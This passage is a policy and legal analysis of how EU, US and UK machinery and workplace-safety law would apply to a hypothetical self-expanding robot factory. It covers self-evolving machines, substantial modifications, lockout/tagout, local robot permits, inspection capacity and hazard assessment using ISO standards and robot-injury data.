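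The European Commission's guide to the regulation may settle this, although it will not be legally binding. The Machinery Expert Group approved four chapters of the guide on 5 November 2026, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by IBF Solutions, which supplies compliance software. The chapters cover cybersecurity and control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

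Operators can avoid Part A by keeping learning software out of safety functions. A robot might use AI to plan its movements while a simple, fixed controller cuts the power if anyone comes too close. This would often be good engineering, since engineers can test a fixed controller far more thoroughly than learning software. The law's narrow list encourages a safer design for individual robots, but leaves the company to judge the safety of the plant's most powerful software.

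If a design needs a certificate, the certificate can be valid for up to five years, long enough for the example plant to grow to 32,000 robots.

### Duties on machines that learn

Module A is only a procedure, so a company that uses it must still meet every relevant requirement in Annex III. Several of these are new and deal with machines that can change their own behaviour.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from the machine's intended self-evolution that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. A company that expects its robots to learn new assembly methods must therefore consider what those methods could do to people nearby. It need not predict behaviour that nobody intended or could foresee, which worries researchers most. The wording also fits poorly with robots that a factory builds for its own use, because they never go on the market. A recital on future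 software in the Machinery Regulation mentions both placing a machine on the market and putting it into service, and officials should read the duty as covering both.

A control system must also keep a self-evolving machine from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space". This limit is strict for a robot that tightens screws at one bench. For a robot that extends the factory, the manufacturer might define the task as construction and the space as the entire site, and the limit would then rule out very little. However, the risk assessment must cover everything the machine may do in that space, so a broader definition requires a longer assessment. An inspector who finds a task described in a few general words should be suspicious if the risk assessment isn't very long.

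Annex III of the Machinery Regulation forbids a machine or its operators from changing its settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The ban also applies while the machine is learning. A robot may learn a quicker way to pick up a motor, but it may not raise its own speed limit near people. The rule is less clear when one robot adjusts another. The second robot has not changed itself, and the first is not an operator, because the law defines an operator as a person. Other requirements of the regulation close most of this gap. A machine's settings must not change in an uncontrolled way that could be dangerous, and a connection to another device must not create a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software.

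A self-evolving machine must be able to record how its safety software makes decisions, and this data must remain available for one year. A log of interventions and of the safety software versions installed must remain available for five years after each upload. Authorities can obtain these records by a reasoned request, but the law allows their use only to show whether the machine complies. For the example plant, one year's data would cover about 11.5 million robot-hours, since the fleet doubles during the year. That is too much for an inspector to read, so authorities would need to search it by computer or choose samples.

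One year may also be too short a time to keep the record of safety decisions. If a fault in the first robots passes to those they build and someone notices it 18 months later, the version log would still show what safety software the first robots ran, but the company might already have deleted the record of their safety decisions. The regulation also does not require companies to record which robot built which, so a regulator that wanted to trace an inherited fault would need to add that requirement.

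The rules for autonomous mobile machines matter for plants that run without workers. These machines include driverless carts and, on a natural reading, humanoid robots that walk around by themselves. They must work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, they must also have a supervisory function that lets a person check on them remotely and stop them, start them or move them to a safe position. The machine must be able to run only when this function is active. These requirements come close to banning fully unsupervised operation, but they set no ratio of supervisors to machines, so one person who supervised 1,000 robots could be supervising 8,000 three years later.

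Annex III protects neighbours much less than it protects workers. Its environmental requirements apply only to machinery that spreads pesticides and similar products. The manufacturer of a robot or furnace must still prevent fire and protect people from harmful fumes, but officials would have to use environmental law to control waste, water pollution and emissions from the site as a whole.

### Does planned growth count as a substantial modification?

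Under European law, a person who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after approval takes on the duties of a manufacturer and must carry out a new conformity assessment. This rule may cover fewer of the changes in a self-expanding factory than it first appears to, because Article 3(16) defines the term narrowly and a change must meet every part of the definition.

The change may be physical or digital, so a software update can qualify. It must come after the machine has gone on the market or into service, and the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to change the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Repairs and maintenance that leave the machine compliant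 do not count.

The condition about planning causes the most trouble. The better reading is that a change counts as planned only if the manufacturer foresaw it when first assessing the machine. The recital on risk assessment supports this, because it refers to software developments foreseen when the machine goes on the market or into service. A literal reading would defeat the definition's purpose when the company that runs the plant is also the manufacturer. That company plans nearly every deliberate change, so the definition would almost never apply to its self-made machines, and software could make an extension "planned" just by drawing it up the night before.

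On that reading, planned expansion escapes the rule, but the operator must assess its risks from the start. The Machinery Regulation defines a machine's lifetime to include the modifications that its manufacturer foresees, and protective measures must aim to eliminate risk throughout the foreseeable lifetime. If the operator treats a production line as one machine and writes in the first file that the line will grow from 1,000 robots to 8,000, it must assess the line with 8,000, including the traffic between them, the charging of their batteries and the time needed to stop them all. Merely announcing future growth should not be enough. However, the law sets no minimum level of detail for the plan, and under module A no outsider needs to read it.

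Every new machine also needs its own conformity assessment before first use, regardless of any changes to the machines around it. This applies to a new press even if it is part of a planned extension. If the press is identical to one the company has already assessed, the existing file and declaration may cover it.

| Change at the example plant | Substantial modification? | What the company must do |
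|---|---|---|
| It adds robots of the same model to a line whose first file covers the larger number | No | Mark each robot and make sure it matches the existing file |
| It squeezes extra robots into a line with no such plan, and must add light barriers and alter the safety controls | Yes | Reassess the affected part of the line |
| It installs unplanned software that makes robots faster, but the existing safeguards are still adequate | No | Keep the evidence for that conclusion |
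| It fits heavier arms without having planned to, and the robots need stronger bases to stay upright | Yes | Reassess the robots |
| It replaces a worn gearbox with an identical one that it made | No | Nothing new under this rule |
| Its software designs a new kind of press, and its robots build it | Not relevant, because the press is a new machine | Complete a full assessment of the press |

In the example of the faster robots, much depends on the company's judgment. An increase in risk is not enough unless it also calls for protective measures of the listed kinds, and the company is the first to decide whether it does. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a Dutch industry association's brochure on telling the two kinds of change apart, stresses thorough documentation and risk assessment. If a plant changes every week, an inspector could later check only the written reason for each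 decision.

If a change is substantial, Article 18 limits the work to the machines the change affects, so the company need not repeat tests on the rest of the line. The rule matters most for machines the plant has bought. If the plant's robots make a substantial change to a purchased milling machine, the company becomes the manufacturer of the altered machine and can no longer rely on the original maker's declaration.

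An extension large enough to fill the hall could still fall outside the definition if the operator divided it into hundreds of small changes, none of which required a new safeguard. The definition refers to "a modification" and has no rule for adding changes together. An approval system meant to control growth would need such a rule.

### What did the 2026 AI omnibus change?

Until July 2026, makers of some AI-equipped machines expected to comply with two European laws at once. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) imposes duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes AI systems that serve as safety components in certain products, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Annex I of the Act lists the laws that cover these products. The Act's requirements apply directly alongside the product laws in Section A, but for those in Section B they apply almost entirely through changes to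 the product laws themselves.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products by a year, to the same date.

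The case for the move is that two laws on the same machine might overlap. With one set of rules, machine makers would need only one technical file and one assessment, done by people who know machinery. This matters because about 98% of companies in the industry are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's recitals. But the overlap may not have been serious. According to a recital in the omnibus itself, the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, and companies could already combine the two sets of risk and quality checks.

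The change carries risks for workers and their trade unions. Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to machinery automatically on a fixed date. They now depend on new rules from the Commission, which Parliament or the Council can block within two months, or four if either extends the period. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would need to finish by about the start of April 2028. The omnibus provides no fallback if the Commission is late, although the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on learning machines would still apply.

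Workers may also be told less after the move. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at a workplace. The new machinery rules need not reflect that article, and it does not apply directly to AI that is high-risk only because of a product law in Section B. Other workplace law may still require consultation. A union could also reasonably object that the new rules will be "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act protects fundamental rights such as privacy as well. But the Commission must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and a factory inspector may find one machinery law easier to enforce than two laws that refer to each other.

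The dispute has limited bearing on a self-expanding factory, because the software that decides on growth would rarely have been high-risk as a machinery safety component under the old arrangement either. It would have qualified only if the product needed an outside assessment and the software also protected people or could endanger them by failing. The omnibus clarifies that AI used only for purposes such as automation or "performance optimisation" has no safety function. Planning software could still be high-risk under a separate part of the AI Act, which covers some systems that assign tasks to workers or monitor them, with duties due from 2 December 2027. The same program might therefore face strict rules about how it manages 20 human employees without facing any about whether it may build another 1,000 robots.

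### How could the Commission add self-expanding plants?

A member state could not simply demand its own safety certificate for each new robot. Article 4 of the Machinery Regulation bars governments from obstructing compliant machines for reasons the regulation already covers. Governments may make rules to protect people who install or use machines, provided the rules do not allow changes to the machines that conflict with the regulation. A national licence for a self-expanding plant would be easier to defend legally if it dealt with the site, the workforce and the neighbours.

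The Commission can go further by adding categories to Annex I. It must first find that a category of machinery presents a "serious inherent potential risk", based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The category then goes into Part A, where a notified body is compulsory, if at least one of four further conditions holds. The condition that best fits a self-expanding plant is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new categories of machinery or technologies (Article 6(7)(d)). A second condition, a lack of suitable standards, would probably apply too. The other two depend on repeated accidents or repeated misuse of standards.

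Uncertainty about methods would be easy to show, because no one has assessed a plant that doubles each year, and current methods depend on the manufacturer being able to describe the machine's limits. Serious risk would be harder to show. The Commission must consider past harm, safety defects, near misses and at least four years of accident data, none of which exist for a kind of plant that has not been built. It must also consider any other relevant information, so a lack of accidents does not rule out a listing. Data from large robot fleets or a trial plant could supply some of the missing evidence. If the Commission waited for four years of data on the example plant itself, the fleet would have grown to 16,000 robots by then.

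If a single member state reports a concern about a category missing from the list, the Commission must assess the risk immediately, but it need not act afterwards. To add the category, the Commission must consult experts and stakeholders and adopt a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. It has had this power since July 2024. If no government reports a concern, the subject might come up only in the Commission's reports on the list, due every five years from July 2026.

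A new entry in Annex I would have to describe a category of machinery, since the Commission cannot use the annex to regulate companies or rates of growth. One possible wording is "assemblies of machinery that make machinery to expand themselves, where software can start the expansion without a human decision". This would cover the example plant only if its machines worked as an integral whole. An operator might avoid the entry by keeping the halls technically separate, or by having a manager approve each expansion as a formality.

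A listing would nevertheless change how the law treats planned growth. A manufacturer with a type-examination certificate must tell the notified body about every modification that may affect compliance and get additional approval for it, even if the manufacturer foresaw the change. A plant that builds copies of itself could use this ordinary procedure, with the original plant as the specimen. But the notified body could refuse a certificate only if the design failed the requirements in Annex III, and none of those requirements limits how many copies the plant may build.

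## Applying American and British workplace law

In the European Union, someone must assess a new machine and sign for it before its first use. American workplace law generally has no such step. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes employers responsible for keeping their staff safe. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, writes standards, inspects workplaces and proposes fines. It does not generally approve factories or machines before use, so the example plant could open in most of the United States before anyone at OSHA knew about it. Britain does not license ordinary factories either, but its main safety law protects many more people than the American act does.

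### What an American employer owes, and to whom

The broadest rule in the Act is the general duty clause, set out in the United States Code's *Duties of employers and employees* (2021). It requires an employer to give "each of his employees" a job and a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause them death or serious injury. The duty covers only the employer's own staff, not neighbours, visitors or customers.

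To enforce the clause, OSHA has to prove that a hazard threatened employees, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that a feasible remedy existed. For new kinds of robot, recognition would often be the hardest to prove. In November 2026, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, was still asking the public which hazards of humanoids deserve the most attention and what tests would show how safe the robots are in realistic conditions (Occupational Health & Safety, *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots*, 2026). Answers are due by 22 February 2027, and the notice proposes no rules. An employer could cite this uncertainty in its defence, but that would be unlikely to work for an obvious danger, such as a heavy robot falling on someone.

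National Law Review's *Implementing AI as a Safety Program Ally in Manufacturing Settings* points out that an employer cannot pass its safety duty to a vendor or an algorithm, even when software makes the decisions. OSHA has proposed to narrow the General Duty Clause for "inherently risky" work, but the sectors listed in Haynes Boone's *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (2026), such as motorsport and live entertainment, do not include manufacturing.

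### Guards, locks and guidance on robots

OSHA normally uses the general duty clause only for hazards that no specific standard covers. In a robot factory, its standards on machine guarding and lockout/tagout would cover most hazards. The guarding standard, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires safeguards "to protect the operator and other employees in the machine area" from moving parts, flying chips and sparks. Employers can meet this requirement with a fence, or with an electronic device that stops the machine when someone comes too close.

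The lockout/tagout standard, 29 CFR 1910.147, protects people who repair or clean machines. A technician shuts the machine down, cuts it off from every source of energy with a device such as a disconnect switch or a valve, and fastens a personal lock to that device. The technician then releases any stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm, and checks that no energy remains. In some cases a warning tag can replace the lock. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) lists this standard as OSHA's fourth most frequently cited in fiscal year 2025.

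Lockout works better for a press bolted to the floor, where a wall switch cuts the power, than for a humanoid robot that walks and carries its own battery. Before working on a humanoid, a technician would have to disconnect its battery and keep other robots away. The lockout standard protects only employees, so it allows one robot to repair another with the power on.

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. Its technical manual has a chapter on industrial robot systems that describes typical accidents and safeguards and refers readers to the industry's own standards. The chapter creates no legal duties, but OSHA can use such guidance as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. No binding robot rule is in preparation. The government's July 2026 agenda of planned rules has 30 OSHA entries, and neither the law firm Orr & Reno's summary (2026) nor J. J.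 Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists one on robots.

### When only contractors go inside

Suppose the only people who enter the example plant are 12 maintenance technicians employed by an outside firm, while the operator's staff work in an office in another city. The outside firm owes its technicians the general duty and must follow the guarding and lockout standards. The operator owes the general duty only to its office staff. OSHA's manual for its inspectors says that workers exposed to a general-duty hazard must be employees of the cited company.

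OSHA's policy on shared worksites still lets it cite the operator for breaking a specific standard if the operator creates a hazard or controls the site, even if only another firm's workers are at risk. The lockout standard also requires the operator and the outside firm to tell each other about their lockout procedures.

The operator's liability depends on whether a standard covers the hazard. OSHA could cite the operator for an unguarded press, for example. But if a software update made the robots move differently around people, and no standard covered the danger, the duty would rest mainly with the maintenance firm, which might not know about the update. The firm could refuse to send anyone in, and a well-drafted contract would require the operator to tell it about updates, but the Act does not require such a contract.

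Very little of the Occupational Safety and Health Act applies in halls that nobody enters. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that workers came within reach of the danger or could reasonably have done so. An unguarded press behind a locked door may not be a violation until a technician opens the door. A company with no employees would not be an "employer" under the Act.

Penalties may fall as the workforce shrinks. National Law Review's *Cal/OSHA Proposes Rules With Stiff Penalties for Enterprise-wide and Egregious Violations* (2026) describes a California proposal to impose a separate penalty of up to $162,851 for each employee exposed to one of the worst wilful violations. If all 12 technicians were exposed, the maximum would be about $1.95 million. If the plant instead employed 4,000 people to work the same hours as the 1,000 robots, and all of them were exposed, the maximum would be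 about $651 million. Lower penalties make sense when fewer people are in danger, but they also give a large automated plant less reason to comply.

Another part of the California proposal fits a self-expanding factory better. If an employer's written policy violates a safety standard and applies at several worksites, the state would presume an enterprise-wide violation and could multiply the penalty. An operator that copied an unsafe procedure into each new plant would risk this larger penalty, provided it had employees at those plants.

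### Software in place of a padlock

The lockout standard dates from 1989, and OSHA plans to revise it. At present, push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not count as ways to isolate a machine from its energy. According to O'Connor's *Changing Gears* (2026), this is because a component may fail, a program may contain an error, or a power surge may disrupt the device. OSHA asked for evidence on these devices and on robots in *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019).

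The July 2026 agenda scheduled a proposed rule on lockout/tagout for November. SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November* reproduces the agenda entry, which says that control devices may have become safer and that the present rule conflicts with computer-based controls. The entry classes the change as deregulatory and does not mention robots. The change would probably let employers use certain computer-based controls where they now need a physical lock, but OSHA has not disclosed which controls would qualify or what tests they would have to pass.

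There was no sign of OSHA's proposal to update its 1989 lockout/tagout standard by 5 December 2026. The date has slipped before. Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout update now "long-term" action in latest regulatory agenda* (2023) gave a target of August 2024. After publishing the proposal, OSHA must still take comments and issue a final rule, and the 1989 standard remains in force until then.

The best argument for the change is that it could protect workers during short jobs. 3E's *LOTO 4.0* (2026) reports testimony to Congress by Melissa Peters, an employment lawyer, that many serious incidents happen when workers clear a jam or make a small adjustment and feel pressure not to shut the whole system down. A scanner that stops the machine whenever someone steps close would protect a worker who skips the lockout. An industry standard revised in 2024 already gives such alternatives equal status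 with traditional lockout and also covers cybersecurity.

Adele Abrams, a lawyer who has handled hundreds of workplace deaths, agrees that the rule is out of date but told 3E about a near-fatal accident with a computer-based lockout. After a contractor and the host company misunderstood each other, a crew powered down a computer, and equipment came back on while an electrician was working on it. A padlock on the switch would probably have prevented the accident.

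Some employers already avoid lockout because the standard covers only "unexpected" start-ups. In 1996 a federal appeals court agreed with General Motors that lockout was unnecessary where automated systems ruled out an unexpected start. According to Haynes Boone's *OSHA's Proposed Changes to Lockout/Tagout Rule Issued*, most later decisions by the commission that hears OSHA appeals have followed that reading. OSHA once proposed deleting the word "unexpected", but the standard still includes it.

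For a self-expanding factory, the main question is who can change the software that keeps a machine switched off. If one system plans production, updates the robots and keeps machines off during repairs, a single error or intruder could defeat the protection in every hall at once, which could not happen with padlocks. OSHA could accept computer-based controls but require them to run on separate hardware that the plant's planning software cannot alter.

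### Where approval does come before use

A few American procedures resemble advance approval. An employer that wants to depart from a standard can apply to OSHA for a variance, but it must show that its method is at least as safe. OSHA may inspect the workplace before it decides, and workers can ask for a hearing. The employer needs this permission only for the departure, so a plant that follows every standard never has to apply.

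OSHA requires most electrical equipment at work to have approval, usually from a private testing laboratory that it recognises, such as UL. The laboratory tests a product for dangers such as shock and fire, and does not consider how many copies a factory will install or what those copies will make. If a manufacturer builds equipment to order for one customer, it can instead rely on its own test data, which the employer must keep for inspectors. A plant that builds its own robots would probably claim this exception, though its wording implies that the maker and the customer are different companies.

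OSHA's rule for one type of metal press comes closest to a European certificate. Under 29 CFR 1910.217(h), a press may start its stroke automatically when a sensor detects that the operator's hands are clear, but only after an outside body recognised by OSHA has validated the safety system. OSHA's 2004 review found that no organisation had taken on this role, so manufacturers could not use the method. In September 2025 OSHA was still renewing the paperwork for the rule. Any government that wants outside certification of self-expanding factories should first make sure that an organisation is able and willing to provide it.

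More than 20 states and territories run their own workplace safety programmes for private employers. Their rules must be "at least as effective" as the federal ones (Mondaq, *Another Friday Night Surprise*, 2026) and may be stricter. California requires a safety permit for certain dangerous construction work, including trenches at least five feet deep that a person has to enter. A builder would not need that permit for a trench that only robots enter.

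Since 29 October 2026, San Mateo County, California, has required businesses in its unincorporated areas to have a yearly permit for each mobile autonomous robot at each location, according to National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!* (2026). Businesses must have plans for manual emergency shutdown, and they must supply incident logs and outside safety audits. A trained supervisor must be on the premises whenever a robot works in an area open to the public. In August, KQED reported that the county could be the first to make companies pay for permits before humanoids enter the workplace.

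San Mateo's ordinance directly controls growth by requiring a business to get a new or updated permit before it adds a robot. But it covers only establishments that serve the public, and it excludes fixed-path automation. A factory closed to the public therefore needs no permit for 1,000 humanoids, even though a café needs one for a single robot waiter. If the county extended the rule to factories, the example plant would need permits for another 1,000 robots in its first year and 2,000 in its second, although one application can cover many robots.

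### Inspectors and inspections

Without advance approval, enforcement depends on inspections, and OSHA has fewer inspectors than before. The Labor Department's inspector general counted 736 federal inspectors in January 2026, down from 846 in February 2024, according to Haynes Boone. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) reports one inspector for every 84,000 workers and a loss of more than 180 inspectors in the year to September 2025. That loss is larger than the inspector general's figures suggest, so the two counts probably differ in method. OSHA's head, David Keeling, wants to fill 180 vacancies despite a hiring freeze. State programmes have their own inspectors.

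OSHA carried out 29,229 inspections from April to September 2024 and 23,531 in the same months of 2025, a fall of about 20%, according to internal agency statistics that Democratic senators cited in a letter. These totals are hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Law's report of 17,170 planned inspections in the 2024 fiscal year and about as many in response to complaints, or only about 34,000 in 12 months. The percentage decline is therefore more informative than either total.

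A plant with few workers would also be less likely to attract an inspector. Contractors who visit for a few hours see less than permanent staff and have fewer occasions to complain. When OSHA has selected workplaces by injury rate, it has used reports from sites with at least 20 employees. The example plant could have fewer employees than that even if it ran thousands of robots.

Inspectors can still obtain substantial penalties and safety improvements after someone gets hurt. After a worker's amputation at a glass plant in Ohio, the owner agreed to pay $399,999 in penalties, bring in outside auditors and add safety staff, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Fuyao Agrees to Safety Overhaul After Worker Amputation* (2026). By the time a self-expanding factory reached such an agreement, it might have repeated the same fault in several new halls.

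### American permits to build and open

The example plant would need approvals before opening, mostly from local and state officials outside OSHA. Which approvals it needs would depend on its location and what it does.

| Approval | Who issues it | What officials examine |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning or land-use approval | City or county planning office | Whether the site allows industry; height, traffic, noise, distance from neighbours |
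| Building permit | City or county building department | Structure, exits and fire resistance, before construction starts |
| Electrical permit | Building department or state electrical office | Wiring, grounding and capacity, before the power goes on |
| Fire permits | Local fire department or fire marshal | Sprinklers, alarms, flammable liquids, battery storage |
| Air permit | State or local air agency, or the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Fumes and dust from painting, casting and generators, often before construction |
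| Water permits | State agency or the EPA; local sewer authority | Waste water, and rain that runs off the site |
| Certificate of occupancy | City or county building department | Whether the finished building passed its inspections and suits its stated use |

None of these approvals depends on whether the factory can copy itself. A factory where robots make robots goes through the same checks as one where people make refrigerators, except where the two differ in things like batteries and paint.

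Several of these checks nevertheless slow physical expansion. Building inspectors usually visit at set stages, such as before concrete covers the steel or panels cover the wiring, and the builder has to wait for their approval. These hold points apply equally to a crew of robots, but they control new buildings much better than new machines. An operator that builds a large hall with spare electrical capacity may be able to fill it with mobile robots without another building permit.

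Air permits follow growth more closely because they limit emissions. If the plant released 20 tons of paint solvent a year and its emissions doubled every 12 months, it would pass 100 tons a year after about 28 months. At that level, a plant usually counts as a major source under federal rules and needs an operating permit. Many states require permits for much smaller increases. A plant that bought its parts already painted could double in size several times without approaching the 100-ton threshold.

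Fire rules can also restrict where a hazard can be located. Escondido, California, temporarily stopped approving battery storage facilities after a battery fire forced evacuations in 2024. KPBS's *Escondido adopts strict battery storage safety rules, ending city moratorium* (2026) reports that new facilities need fire suppression, explosion control and a setback of at least 100 feet. The required setback is larger near schools and hospitals, or if a study of the likely smoke plume shows that more distance is needed.

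If each robot in the example plant carried a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, the fleet would hold 2 megawatt-hours at the start and 16 after three years. A fire code for fixed battery banks might not count batteries that move. San Mateo's ordinance covers batteries in robots, and Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a fee that helps pay for inspections, special equipment and training for firefighters. Factories need a similar check on the total energy stored in the fleet, with a new review each time it passes a set amount.

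### Britain's wider duties

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 closes much of the gap in protection for contractors. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees, and section 3 requires them to run their business so as to protect "persons not in his employment who may be affected thereby". Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means an employer must reduce a risk unless the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

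The courts have read section 3 broadly. In a case against the chemical company Associated Octel, a contractor's employee was burned while repairing a tank during a shutdown. The House of Lords held in 1996 that the repair was part of Octel's own business, so Octel owed the man a duty even though another firm employed him. The 12 technicians at the example plant would be in a similar position, and the duty would cover even dangers for which no specific standard exists.

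Section 3 also protects neighbours. In a 1993 case, bacteria from the cooling system of London's Science Museum might have reached people in the street. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, because exposure to a risk was enough. A British inspector could therefore act before any fire broke out if a factory kept a growing stock of robot batteries beside a housing estate.

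The Act also places duties on those who design and make equipment for use at work, including any testing needed to make it safe. This could fill a gap in the European machinery rules, whose sample-testing duty doesn't apply to machines that a company builds and keeps. But the British duty covers equipment designed for people at work to use or operate. An operator might argue that a press designed only for robots falls outside it, although people may still have to set or repair the press.

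The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 add requirements for guards, stop controls and ways to cut off energy. If a machine's safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it before its first use and again after assembly at a new site. Machines that can deteriorate dangerously need further inspections at suitable intervals. The employer must record the results. "Use" includes starting, stopping, programming and repairing a machine, so the rules can cover a robot that an employee controls from another building.

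The competent person may be one of the employer's staff, and the regulations do not require the employer to send the results to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The inspections also cover only individual machines, so a thousand sound installation reports would not show whether the plant could stop all its robots at once, or whether the robots shared a design fault that the inspection did not cover.

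British law leaves other gaps. Section 3 binds employers, so a company with no employees would have only the narrower duties that apply to whoever controls the premises. Neither the Act nor the 1998 regulations limit how fast a plant may grow, and an ordinary factory needs no safety licence, unlike a nuclear site. An inspector could object to expansion only by showing that it created a risk to health or safety that the operator could reasonably reduce.

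Inspectors might not hear about the expansion in time. Under Britain's 2015 construction safety regulations, a client must notify the regulator of a project if it will last more than 30 working days and have more than 20 workers on site at once, or if it will take more than 500 person-days. If five people and a fleet of robots built a new hall in 90 working days, the project would take only 450 person-days, so the operator would not have to notify the regulator under that rule.

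## Assessing the hazards before start-up

Before a self-expanding factory started up, a regulator that heard about it in time would want to know what could go wrong. European machinery law already requires manufacturers to assess the risks of each machine. The usual method comes from ISO 12100, a machine-safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The assessor defines the machine's limits, lists its hazards, estimates the risk from each and reduces any risk that is too high. The assessor then repeats the steps, because a safeguard can create new hazards.

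### Limits and hazards

ISO 12100 requires limits of use, space and time, such as what the machine is for, who may come near it, how far it can move and how long its parts will last. For the example plant, the limits would also have to include size. An assessment of the plant with 1,000 robots is a poor guide to its hazards with 8,000, because traffic, battery charging and escape routes all change as the halls fill up. The operator could assess the plant at the largest size it plans, or set a size at which the assessment expires. The second option is safer if nobody can yet describe the later halls. The limits should also include the software version and the products the plant may make.

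The list of hazards should cover every stage of the plant's life, from assembly to scrapping, and include breakdowns and foreseeable misuse. In a plant with few people, it makes sense to start with the tasks that bring a person near a robot. The 12 visiting technicians might clear jams, clean sensors, change gearboxes and pick up robots that have fallen over.

### What the injury records show

Those are the kinds of job in which robots have most often killed people. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm a robot's part in the death. The search found 41 deaths, and 24 of the descriptions (58.5%) mentioned maintenance. In 32 cases the robot hit or trapped the victim while moving under its own power. Of the 17 descriptions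 that specified the maintenance work, 12 involved small jobs: clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

Maintenance was involved in 42.1% of the deaths up to 2004 and 72.7% of those from 2005 onwards. The increase may only reflect fuller descriptions in later years, and Layne treats the percentages as minimums. The data do not include hours worked, so they cannot be used to calculate how much more dangerous maintenance is per hour than ordinary production. This matters less for a plant without regular workers, because most of the remaining human work is maintenance.

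The true number of deaths is probably higher. Layne thought the keyword search had missed some, and Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that NIOSH, Layne's own institute, had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015.

Newer studies also cover injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims to a state insurer that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, which is encouraging as robots were spreading, but the study gives no rate per robot. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so switching it off would not have prevented the injury. Slips, trips and falls made up 10.6% of claims but 29.5% of the cost.

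Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. They found 54 accidents with stationary robots, in which people mainly lost fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, and 23 with mobile robots, in which people mainly broke legs and feet. Hardly any humanoids worked in factories during that period, so the records are good evidence about the danger of reaching into a robot's workspace but almost none about the danger of a 90-kilogram humanoid falling over.

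### Reducing risk and setting reliability

ISO 12100 ranks designing the hazard out as the best way to reduce a risk, followed by guards and protective devices, then warnings and training. The designer might let technicians clear a jammed parts feeder from outside the robots' area. If that is impossible, a gate could stop the robots when it opens. A warning sign is the weakest option, since people in a hurry ignore signs. In the example plant, robots could carry broken machines to a separate repair bay, so that technicians rarely need to enter the halls.

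The gate works only if its switch, wiring and controller work. The standard ISO 13849 grades the reliability of such safety functions in five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e. Another standard, IEC 61508, uses safety integrity levels for the same purpose. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that the level a function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how long people are exposed and whether they could avoid harm. A falling robot could kill a technician who rarely enters but has little chance of getting out of the way. In this case, the ISO 13849 risk graph, reproduced by Certifico, calls for level d.

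The table takes its failure limits from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* and applies them to one safety function on each of the example plant's 1,000 robots.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failures a year across the plant, at that limit | Failure-free hours needed to show it | Time for the plant to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 800 | 30,000 | 1.4 days |
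| b | 1 in 100,000 | 80 | 300,000 | 2 weeks |
| c | 3 in 1 million | 24 | 1 million | 6 weeks |
| d | 1 in 1 million | 8 | 3 million | 4.5 months |
| e | 1 in 10 million | 0.8 | 30 million | 3.75 years |

The risk graph does not account for the number of robots. With 8,000 robots, a safety function that only just met level d could fail dangerously 64 times a year across the fleet. A dangerous failure hurts someone only if a person is within reach, so the risk to one technician depends mainly on how many hours they spend near working robots. But a fleet that doubles needs about twice as many repairs. The operator should therefore report the total hours people spend near working robots, and either hold that total down as the plant grows or use more reliable safeguards.

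### Standards for arms and for robots that balance

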